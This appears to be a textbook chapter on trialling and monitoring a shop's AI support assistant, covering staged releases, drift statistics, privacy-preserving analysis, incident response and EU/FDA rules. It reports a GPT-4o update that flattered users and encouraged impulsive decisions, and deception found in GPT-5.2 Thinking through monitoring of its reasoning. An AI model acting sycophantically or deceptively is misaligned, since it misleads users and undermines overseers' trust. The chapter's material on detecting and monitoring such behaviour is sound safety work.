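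Shadow deployment means running a system on live inputs without letting its outputs affect anyone. For two weeks, staff answer customers as before while the assistant writes replies that no customer sees. The shop learns how the system handles Saturday traffic, what it costs and how often the filter blocks harmless messages. Graders can compare the assistant's replies with the staff's without knowing who wrote each one, and the staff's replies also give the shop the human baseline it lacked. The programmer must replace any tool that can take actions, such as the refund system, with a dummy that only records the request.

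In a supervised trial, staff see the assistant's draft, correct it if necessary and send it. The shop can now observe customers' reactions, but complaints will understate the assistant's errors. If 10 per cent of drafts are wrong and staff catch four-fifths of them, only 2 per cent of customers get a wrong answer. The manager should therefore have someone grade the original drafts. Staff may also check less carefully as they get used to good drafts. A supervisor can measure this by planting a few wrong drafts and intercepting any that staff approve.

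### How a staged release can mislead

A staged release gives the system to a small share of users first and widens access only if it meets set limits. The users' reactions are real, but the trial can still measure the wrong thing, as OpenAI found with an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence it had before release:

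| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests | Generally good |
| A/B test, which gives different versions to different users | The small group of users with the new version seemed to like it |
| Expert testers | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| A test for sycophancy | Not part of the release process |

OpenAI launched the update because users had reacted well. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce it. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

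The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One change trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes can favour agreeable replies. The A/B test also used these ratings as a measure of success. A model trained on the ratings was likely to score well on them, so the trial was poor evidence about sycophancy. A larger trial with the same measures might only have made OpenAI more confident in the update.

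OpenAI said it would let behaviour problems block a release even when the A/B results look good, and would give more weight to testers' judgement. It added sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an optional early trial for some updates. It also promised to announce even small updates and their known limitations. These changes address how OpenAI detects the problem, but experts cited by Fortune (2025) thought that fully fixing sycophancy would require more substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

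By December, OpenAI was checking the replies in a trial as well as users' reactions. It reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive in 1.6 per cent of pre-release A/B traffic, based on automated monitoring of the model's reasoning. The shop can likewise grade replies for accuracy, even when customers rate them highly. If an experienced employee feels that something is wrong, the manager can ask for examples and turn them into a test. Otherwise she must either ignore the doubt or let any vague worry stop the release.

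### Setting the limits in advance

The manager writes down her limits before seeing the results, because afterwards she may be tempted to choose ones the assistant has met. Suppose she expects wrong answers in about 6 per cent of conversations and won't accept them in more than 10 per cent. At each stage, staff grade 400 random conversations, and she widens the release only if at most 29 contain a wrong answer.

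An assistant with a true error rate of 10 per cent would meet this limit less than 4 per cent of the time, while one with a rate of 6 per cent would meet it about 87 per cent of the time. With only 100 graded conversations, the limit would have to be four wrong answers to give similar protection against passing the assistant with the 10 per cent rate, and the one with the 6 per cent rate would then pass only 28 per cent of the time.

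| Share of customers | Minimum before deciding | Widen only if |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 400 graded conversations and 14 days | At most 29 have a wrong answer |
| 10% | 400 new graded conversations and 14 days | The same, and telephone calls are at most 2 points above those of customers without the assistant |
| 50% | 400 new graded conversations and 30 days | The same |

At any stage, she pauses the release if the assistant grants an improper discount or gives a dangerous instruction. She can check for these failures every day, but should decide whether to widen the release only once per stage. If she graded 400 new conversations every week and widened the release after the first good result, an assistant with a 10 per cent error rate would have about a 14 per cent chance of being released more widely within four weeks.

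The telephone limit applies from the second stage because the first has too few conversations. If customers send four messages per conversation, the 2 per cent of customers in the first stage produce about 1,400 conversations in two weeks. If a tenth of customers normally telephone, chance alone could shift the measured difference in that share by about 1.6 percentage points either way. With 7,000 conversations at the second stage, this margin falls to about 0.7 points.

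Fourteen days cover two weekends, but some harm takes longer to appear. A customer who is wrongly told she has 60 days to return a kettle may not discover the error until day 50. Staff can find it on the first day by reading the conversation, so the shop shouldn't rely on complaints alone. Even if staff read 400 conversations and find no dangerous instructions, the true rate could still be 0.75 per cent, so a program should also search all the other conversations for risky phrases.

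The gateway should assign customers to the assistant at random, because volunteers may be more patient or more interested in AI than other customers. It should also keep each customer in the same group. If a supplier changes the model partway through a stage, the count starts again.

### What EU law allows

The shop's assistant needs no approval under the AI Act's rules for real-world testing, though data-protection law still applies. Those rules do require approval to test the high-risk version, which ranks job applicants, on real applicants before it goes on the market.

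Article 60 allows such trials outside a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which an authority supervises the development and testing of AI. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, the amended article covers the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, and some regulated products. The testing plan must describe the trial's aims, methods, places, people, duration and monitoring. The system's provider must send the plan to the national market surveillance authority, get its approval and register the test, according to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.60*. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the test counts as approved unless national law requires an explicit decision.

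The provider also needs each participant's freely given, informed consent before the test begins. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions* gives the text of the requirement, which includes telling participants about the test's purpose and any inconvenience. The 2026 amendments added *Article 60a*, which lets member states allow real-world tests of another group of products, including cars and aircraft, under frameworks they adopt themselves.

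WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024), written before the amendments, notes that processing personal data in a sandbox must not lead to decisions that affect the people concerned. This restriction is easier to meet in a shadow deployment than in a staged release.

Requiring consent also changes which applicants the recruitment trial covers. Those who fear that software will treat them unfairly may refuse, and they may be the ones with unusual careers that the system handles worst. The shop can compare participants' applications with the rest, as far as data-protection law allows, and reweight the results. But if nobody with a long career break takes part, reweighting can't show how the system would rank such people.

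## Monitoring the system in operation and acting on what is found

The shop's manager learns from a staged release how well the assistant worked during those weeks. Afterwards, the supplier can still change the model, manufacturers can recall toasters, and customers can find new ways to ask for a discount. Post-deployment monitoring means measuring a system repeatedly once it is in use. Its main purpose is to detect drift, a change over time in the inputs or the system's behaviour, soon enough for someone to act.

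### What NIST found about current practice

NIST's report AI 800-4, published in March 2026, describes how far organisations have got with monitoring AI systems in operation. Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025, attended by 33 federal specialists, 26 outside experts and 157 members of a NIST consortium. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by subject, which produced six categories of monitoring. The last column of the table applies them to the shop.

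| Category | What it asks | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of replies with a wrong answer |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Reply times, cost and outages |
| Human factors | Is it clear and useful to people? | Customers who telephone after getting an answer |
| Security | Does it withstand attack and misuse? | Attempts to obtain a discount, and how many succeed |
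| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Whether customers learn that they are using AI |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people more widely? | Whether some groups of customers get worse help |

Workshop participants talked about human factors more than the papers did, while the papers gave more space to security. Rao and colleagues suggest that human factors may be under-researched. The shop's monitoring is similarly uneven, since its server records reply times to the millisecond but not why a customer gave up.

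The participants' most basic complaint was the lack of trusted standards. They often didn't know what to measure, how large a change should worry them, or what to do when they found one. They could also see little of the components that other companies ran. Model developers often don't know how people use their models unless deployers tell them. Companies have few incentives to share information about incidents, and their logs may contain personal data that they can't legally pass on. The public databases of AI incidents also use different criteria from one another.

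AI 800-4 documents these challenges but doesn't prescribe methods, so it gives deployers no sample sizes or alarm thresholds. The workshop evidence consists of near-verbatim notes of anonymous remarks, which show what practitioners find difficult but not how often each difficulty causes harm.

### A monitoring plan for the assistant

The programmer keeps the step-by-step log that she used to test the assembled system, and adds the version of every component and document. Otherwise she might see that replies got worse on 9 June but not notice that the filter's supplier had released an update the day before.

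Each week staff grade 400 replies, one from each of 400 random conversations, because replies in the same conversation tend to share errors. They also read replies that triggered an alert or a complaint, but leave these out of the error rate because those replies were chosen for looking suspicious. Graders' standards can also change over time, so the manager mixes in 40 replies that staff graded in March, without telling the graders which ones they are. If the graders now mark more of those 40 wrong, they have become stricter, and a rise in the error rate may not reflect any change in the assistant.

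To measure input drift, a program sorts messages by topic and compares each topic's current share, *q*, with its share in a reference month, *p*. One common measure is the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (*q* − *p*) × ln(*q*/*p*)

The sum covers all the topics. In this example the current week follows a toaster recall:

| Topic | Reference month | Current week | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
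| Deliveries | 50% | 30% | 0.102 |
| Returns | 30% | 25% | 0.009 |
| Faults | 15% | 40% | 0.245 |
| Complaints | 5% | 5% | 0 |

The total is 0.36. A rule of thumb from credit scoring treats anything above 0.25 as a large shift, but there is no particular reason to trust that threshold for chat messages. Staff can use the index to decide which replies to grade next, but it doesn't show whether the assistant answers the new questions badly.

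Output drift is just as easy to track. The programmer plots the length of replies, the share of replies the filter blocks, and the share of conversations the assistant passes to staff. Neither kind of measure detects concept shift, such as a change in the returns deadline, so whoever changes the policy has to tell the programmer.

She also reruns the 500 private questions every week and uses the same paired test as for the hosted model to compare the results. At half a cent per reply, one run costs $2.50. She tracks cost and speed, recording the slowest 5 per cent of replies as well as the average, because a few very slow replies hardly affect an average.

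Complaints are useful but unrepresentative. Participants in NIST's workshops warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. The shop can add outcomes it already records, such as telephone calls within a week of a conversation and returns that staff had to refuse. It should count complaints and these outcomes by the date of the conversation rather than the date they were reported. If half of all complaints arrive more than a month after the conversation, last week's conversations will look better than those from the spring, so the manager should compare conversations only over equal follow-up periods.

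No single organisation sees all of this:

| Signal | What the shop sees | What the model's supplier sees |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Every step except those inside hosted services | Requests to its own service |
| Human grades | All of them | Only those the shop shares |
| Input and output drift | Its own customers | Its customers together, as far as contracts allow |
| Fixed test questions | That the answers changed | What it changed, and when |
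| Cost and speed | Its bill and its waiting times | Which servers were slow or faulty |
| Complaints and later outcomes | Calls, returns and refunds | Hardly anything |
| The same fault at other companies | Hardly anything | Reports from many customers |

The signals are more informative together. If accuracy on the fixed questions falls, one of the components has probably changed. If that accuracy holds steady while the grades of live replies fall, the customers or the facts are more likely to have changed. If both hold steady and complaints rise, the graders may be using the wrong standard, for example by accepting replies that give the correct deadline but omit the return address.

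### How many replies to grade

Suppose 2 per cent of replies are wrong, and the manager wants to notice if this rises to 3 per cent. She compares *n* graded replies from before with *n* from after. The standard error of the difference, its typical size by chance, is

√((0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97)/*n*) = √(0.0487/*n*)

At the 5 per cent level, a difference counts as significant if it is larger than 1.96 standard errors. The measured difference will itself vary around the true one. To have an 80 per cent chance of passing the threshold (80 per cent power), the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all:

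0.01 = 2.80 × √(0.0487/*n*)

*n* = (2.80/0.01)² × 0.0487 ≈ 3,800

She therefore needs about 3,800 graded replies in each period. Larger rises take far fewer:

| Rise from 2% to | Graded replies in each period | Hours, at one minute per reply |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 13,800 | 230 |
| 3% | 3,800 | 64 |
| 4% | 1,140 | 19 |
| 6% | 370 | 6 |

At 400 replies a week, collecting a sample of 3,800 takes more than nine weeks. With 20,000 replies a day, the extra percentage point of errors would produce about 13,000 more wrong answers in that time. Weekly sampling will reveal a sudden collapse within days but is poor at detecting slow decline.

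One remedy is to grade a very large sample once, so that the manager knows the original 2 per cent almost exactly. About 1,750 new replies would then be enough. Another is to accumulate the evidence instead of comparing two blocks. In a CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, each wrong reply adds ln(0.03/0.02), or 0.405, to a running total, and each correct one subtracts 0.010, but the total never goes below zero. It tends to climb if the error rate is 3 per cent and to fall back towards zero if the rate is 2 per cent.

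If the programmer sets the alarm at 4, the chart detects a rise to 3 per cent after about 1,400 graded replies on average, or three and a half weeks. It gives a false alarm roughly once in 30,000 replies, or once in 17 months. These figures assume that the original rate really was 2 per cent. If it was 2.5 per cent, false alarms will be much more frequent.

### When most alerts are false

Random samples are no use for very rare failures, so the shop also has a program check every reply for dangerous instructions. Suppose one reply in a thousand is bad, and the detector catches 90 per cent of bad replies and wrongly flags 1 per cent of good ones. By the formula used for Epic's sepsis alerts, the share of alerts that are right is

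(0.001 × 0.90)/(0.001 × 0.90 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.083

On an ordinary day, 20 of the 20,000 replies are harmful. The detector flags 18 of them and about 200 harmless ones, so only about 8 per cent of its alerts are correct. Staff who read 11 harmless replies for every harmful one may start dismissing alerts without reading them properly.

| Detector and conditions | Alerts a day | Share that are right |
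|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, 1% false alarms, one bad reply in 1,000 | 218 | 8% |
| Catches 99%, 1% false alarms, one in 1,000 | 220 | 9% |
| Catches 90%, 0.1% false alarms, one in 1,000 | 38 | 47% |
| Catches 90%, 1% false alarms, one in 100 | 378 | 48% |

Cutting false alarms greatly improves the share of flagged replies that are actually bad, while catching more of the bad replies hardly improves it. The shop could send flagged replies to a second, slower detector before a person reads them, though this helps less if both detectors make the same mistakes.

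The number of alerts is also a poor measure of danger. If bad replies doubled from 20 to 40 a day, alerts would rise from 218 to about 236, and the daily count already varies by about 15 either way by chance. Staff have to read the alerts, or a random sample of them, and count how many are correct.

### Privacy, and what protecting it costs

To monitor the assistant, someone or something has to read customers' conversations, which may include addresses, payment problems or an account of an injury. The shop can strip names and order numbers before grading and let only a few people see the text. It also has to choose when to delete the text. If it deletes everything after 30 days and a customer discovers on day 50 that the assistant gave them the wrong returns deadline, the shop can't check what the assistant said or find others who got the same answer. It could delete the messages early but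 keep a record of the component versions and retrieved passages for longer.

Large AI companies have the same problem with millions of conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe an early answer from Anthropic, in which language models read the conversations so that analysts see only summaries of groups:

1. A model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
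2. The program converts these answers into numbers that represent their meaning and groups similar ones.
3. It discards groups with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A second model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the summaries and removes any that still contain private information.

Clio put 94 per cent of 19,476 invented conversations, whose subjects the researchers knew, in the right category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. A check on 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final summaries. Processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that price, the shop could summarise its 5,000 conversations a day for about $2.50.

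Clio also revealed faults in Anthropic's safety filters. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how worrying each conversation was, then compared the ratings with the filters' flags for each group of conversations. The filters often flagged harmless advice on job applications and missed translations of sexually explicit text. The shop could use the same comparison to check whether its filter blocks people who ask about descaling.

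Clio's privacy protections make its results less detailed. It discards small groups, which also removes rare events, so it can't find an isolated case of extreme misuse. For safety investigations, Anthropic therefore drops the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and lets a few authorised staff trace results to individual accounts. The strong privacy claims made for research on general usage don't apply to these investigations. Tamkin and colleagues add that Clio can't prove that a behaviour is absent or show what people did after a conversation.

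Analysts also cannot easily check the summaries against the conversations. In 2026 Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each study about 250,000 conversations without seeing the text. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that the work was slow and that badly worded questions produced misleading categories. The teams had tested their questions on WildChat, the public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there failed on the Claude conversations.

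Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a mistake the shop could easily make. If the programmer asks a model what the assistant did wrong in each conversation, the model will name a fault every time, however small. She has to let the model answer "nothing notable", or the results will exaggerate the problem.

It is disputed how well the protection works. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the data for the three studies and couldn't. But Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, found in tests on a local copy of Clio that its layers of protection can fail together and leak private information. (Kairouz also worked on a competing system at Google.)

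That newer system offers a mathematical guarantee. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes its use in Google's Recorder app, which transcribes speech on a phone. If the user has agreed to share data, the phone encrypts some transcripts and sends them to a trusted execution environment, the kind of protected hardware that can also prove which model a host is running. A key service releases the decryption key only to processing steps that the phone has approved. Inside the environment, a small open model assigns each transcript to a topic, and Google receives only the totals, with random noise added.

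The noise provides differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect the published result. In its simplest form, for any possible result,

Pr(result with her data) ≤ *e*^ε × Pr(result without her data)

and the same holds with the two sides exchanged. Google's example uses ε = 1, so including a user's data can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely. The guarantee covers the totals whatever question the analyst asks the model, even one designed to single somebody out. It still relies on the protected hardware, which has known weaknesses.

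Again, the loss of accuracy matters mainly for rare events. Suppose each user contributes one transcript. With a standard form of noise and ε = 1, each total is within about 3 of its true value 95 per cent of the time. That margin doesn't matter for a topic with 2,000 transcripts, but an analyst couldn't tell whether a dangerous error had happened twice or not at all. If each user could contribute ten transcripts, the margin would grow to about 30.

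The analyst also has to choose the topics in advance, whereas Clio can find groups that nobody expected. *Urania* (2025) tries to combine the two by grouping and summarising chatbot conversations with a differential-privacy guarantee for the whole process. Lagzdin and Ramage report that their system can also run a model that grades the app's summaries, so a company could measure errors without reading anyone's recordings.

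The shop is too small to build any of this, and it can't count on its supplier to do it. Neither the usage results in the Clio paper nor the three outside studies of 2026 covered business customers or companies that use Anthropic's API. The shop's own staff have to read a small sample, and the shop has to tell customers this in its privacy notice.

### Responding when something goes wrong

A grader might find that the assistant told a customer to rinse her toaster under the tap. A participant in NIST's workshops asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" The manager needs to decide this before launch, including who may switch off the assistant on weekends.

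The programmer first contains the harm by setting the gateway to send every question about cleaning appliances to staff. Before she changes anything else, she copies the database, settings and logs, because a repair could destroy the evidence of what went wrong. If she doesn't know how far the fault extends, she switches off more than seems necessary and restores it later. If a component were compromised, as with the malicious LiteLLM releases, she would instead disconnect the server and replace every password it held, because malware can keep stealing data while the replies look normal.

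Customers then need a fallback. Staff can take over the cleaning questions, but they can't replace the assistant in a complete shutdown if they can handle 500 conversations a day and it handles 5,000. The shop then needs something simpler, such as a page of standard answers and a contact form, with a reply promised by the next day. The shop can also return to an earlier version of the faulty component, if it has kept one and the supplier still runs it. Staff should try out each fallback before they need it.

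Next the programmer looks for the component at fault. She sees in the log that the search found the right manual and the model repeated the passage's instructions. But the program that extracts text from manuals had merged two columns of a table, so the passage lists the instructions for washing the crumb tray beside the toaster itself. If she had found nothing wrong in the log before the model's reply, she would have replayed the question, changing one component at a time.

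She searches the logs for that passage and finds 23 customers who received it. The shop warns them at once, before she finishes investigating, because one of them may wash a toaster in the meantime. It then sends the database company the manual, the page number, the software version, and the expected and actual text. The company doesn't need the customers' messages. The shop should also tell the manufacturer, since other shops may use the same manual.

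Finally, the programmer corrects the passage and checks every other manual with a similar table. She adds the toaster question to the private test set and reruns the questions on cleaning and safety. When she restores the service, staff read every reply about cleaning for the first few days. A single correct answer would not show that the repair worked, because the assistant's replies vary.

### Which change calls for which retest

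Most retests follow a known change, not an incident. Rao and colleagues list the question of when to test again among those that practitioners haven't settled, so these rules are a reasonable starting point for the shop, not a standard:

| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| New version of the hosted model | All private questions, refusals, malicious instructions and the whole assistant, then a staged release |
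| Unexplained change in the fixed-question results | The same questions again, several times each, then a query to the supplier |
| Fine-tuning | The same as for a new model, plus a search for backdoors |
| Gateway or package update | Origin and file hash, then the whole assistant, including long conversations and cost |
| New filter or blocking score | Harmful and harmless messages, inside the shop's own gateway |
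| New or changed document | The extracted text, duplicates, and questions on that subject |
| New standing instructions | All private questions and refusals |
| Change in policy or law | The reference answers first, then the questions that depend on them |
| New language, country or group of customers | A fresh sample of real messages, with new test questions if necessary |
| New use, such as processing refunds automatically | Nearly everything, starting with which failures are acceptable |

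The shop can make the small retests automatic, so nobody can publish a changed document until the system passes the questions about it. It also needs a full retest at fixed intervals, perhaps every six months, because many small changes can together alter the system substantially even if none of them triggers a large test.

### Legal duties in the EU and the work of the FDA

Articles 72 and 73 of the EU's AI Act cover only high-risk systems, so they would apply to the version that ranks job applicants but not to the returns assistant. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a plan for collecting and analysing data on how the system performs throughout its life. Deployers may supply some of the data. The plan must suit the system's risks and forms part of the technical documentation.

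Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) repeats the Act's definition, which covers malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious injury to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. A ranking system that unlawfully rejected women could therefore cause a serious incident even if nobody was injured.

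Jones Walker (2025) puts the deadlines at two to 15 days, depending on severity. Makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk report separately, to the EU's AI Office, on the schedule in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*:

| Incident | Provider of a high-risk system | Maker of a model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
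| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of model weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days, or 2 if the infringement is widespread | 15 days |

These are maximum time limits, and a provider can send an incomplete first report and add to it later. Until it has told the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect the investigation, which is another reason to copy everything before making changes.

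The starting date is less clear. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026, but A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026) says the high-risk duties in Chapter III of the Act now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, but they bind only providers of high-risk systems, which Chapter III defines, so their duties probably take effect in practice on the later dates. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* also describes the delay as covering obligations on high-risk systems in general. A company that already ranks applicants should take legal advice and start recording incidents now, since it will need the records in any case.

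In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many medical AI products as devices. In September 2025 it asked for public comment on how to measure their performance in actual use, including which signs of decline should trigger a response. The request created no new duties. The FDA also lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan (guidance updated August 2025), which describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make and how it will test each one. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The shop's table of retests serves a similar purpose, but no regulator has checked it.

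### Whether monitoring makes customers the test subjects

A critic could fairly object that the shop finds faults by letting customers run into them. The woman with the toaster hadn't agreed to test the system, yet she took the risk while the shop got the information and the supplier perhaps got a better model. Monitoring may even encourage managers to release a system early, if they believe they can fix whatever turns up.

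The shop couldn't have found some failures before release. Before the toaster recall, nobody could have tested how the assistant would answer questions about it. A fault that affects one reply in 100,000 will probably not appear in 3,000 tests, and no laboratory test shows what a supplier will change in June. Customers would meet these failures even without monitoring, but the shop would take longer to notice and more people would be affected.

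This reply justifies monitoring, but it doesn't excuse a fault that the shop could have found at reasonable cost before release. The toaster advice is such a fault, because comparing the extracted text with the original page would have revealed it. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update is a partial example, since some expert testers had already noticed that its behaviour was slightly off. After each incident, the manager can ask which earlier test would have caught the fault. If an inexpensive test would often have caught it, she is relying on customers to find faults that she could have found herself.

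She may also leave more to monitoring when the people affected can recognise a mistake and recover from it. Someone who gets the wrong delivery date will usually find out within days, and the shop can apologise or refund the postage. A job applicant whom a ranking system unfairly rejects may never learn why, and can't complain about an error they don't know of. The recruitment system therefore needs much more evidence before release, and people to check some of its rejections afterwards. The shop can tell customers that its assistant is an AI, make it easy to reach a person, and honour a wrong answer when a customer has relied on it, for example by accepting a kettle returned on day 50 if the assistant promised 60 days.
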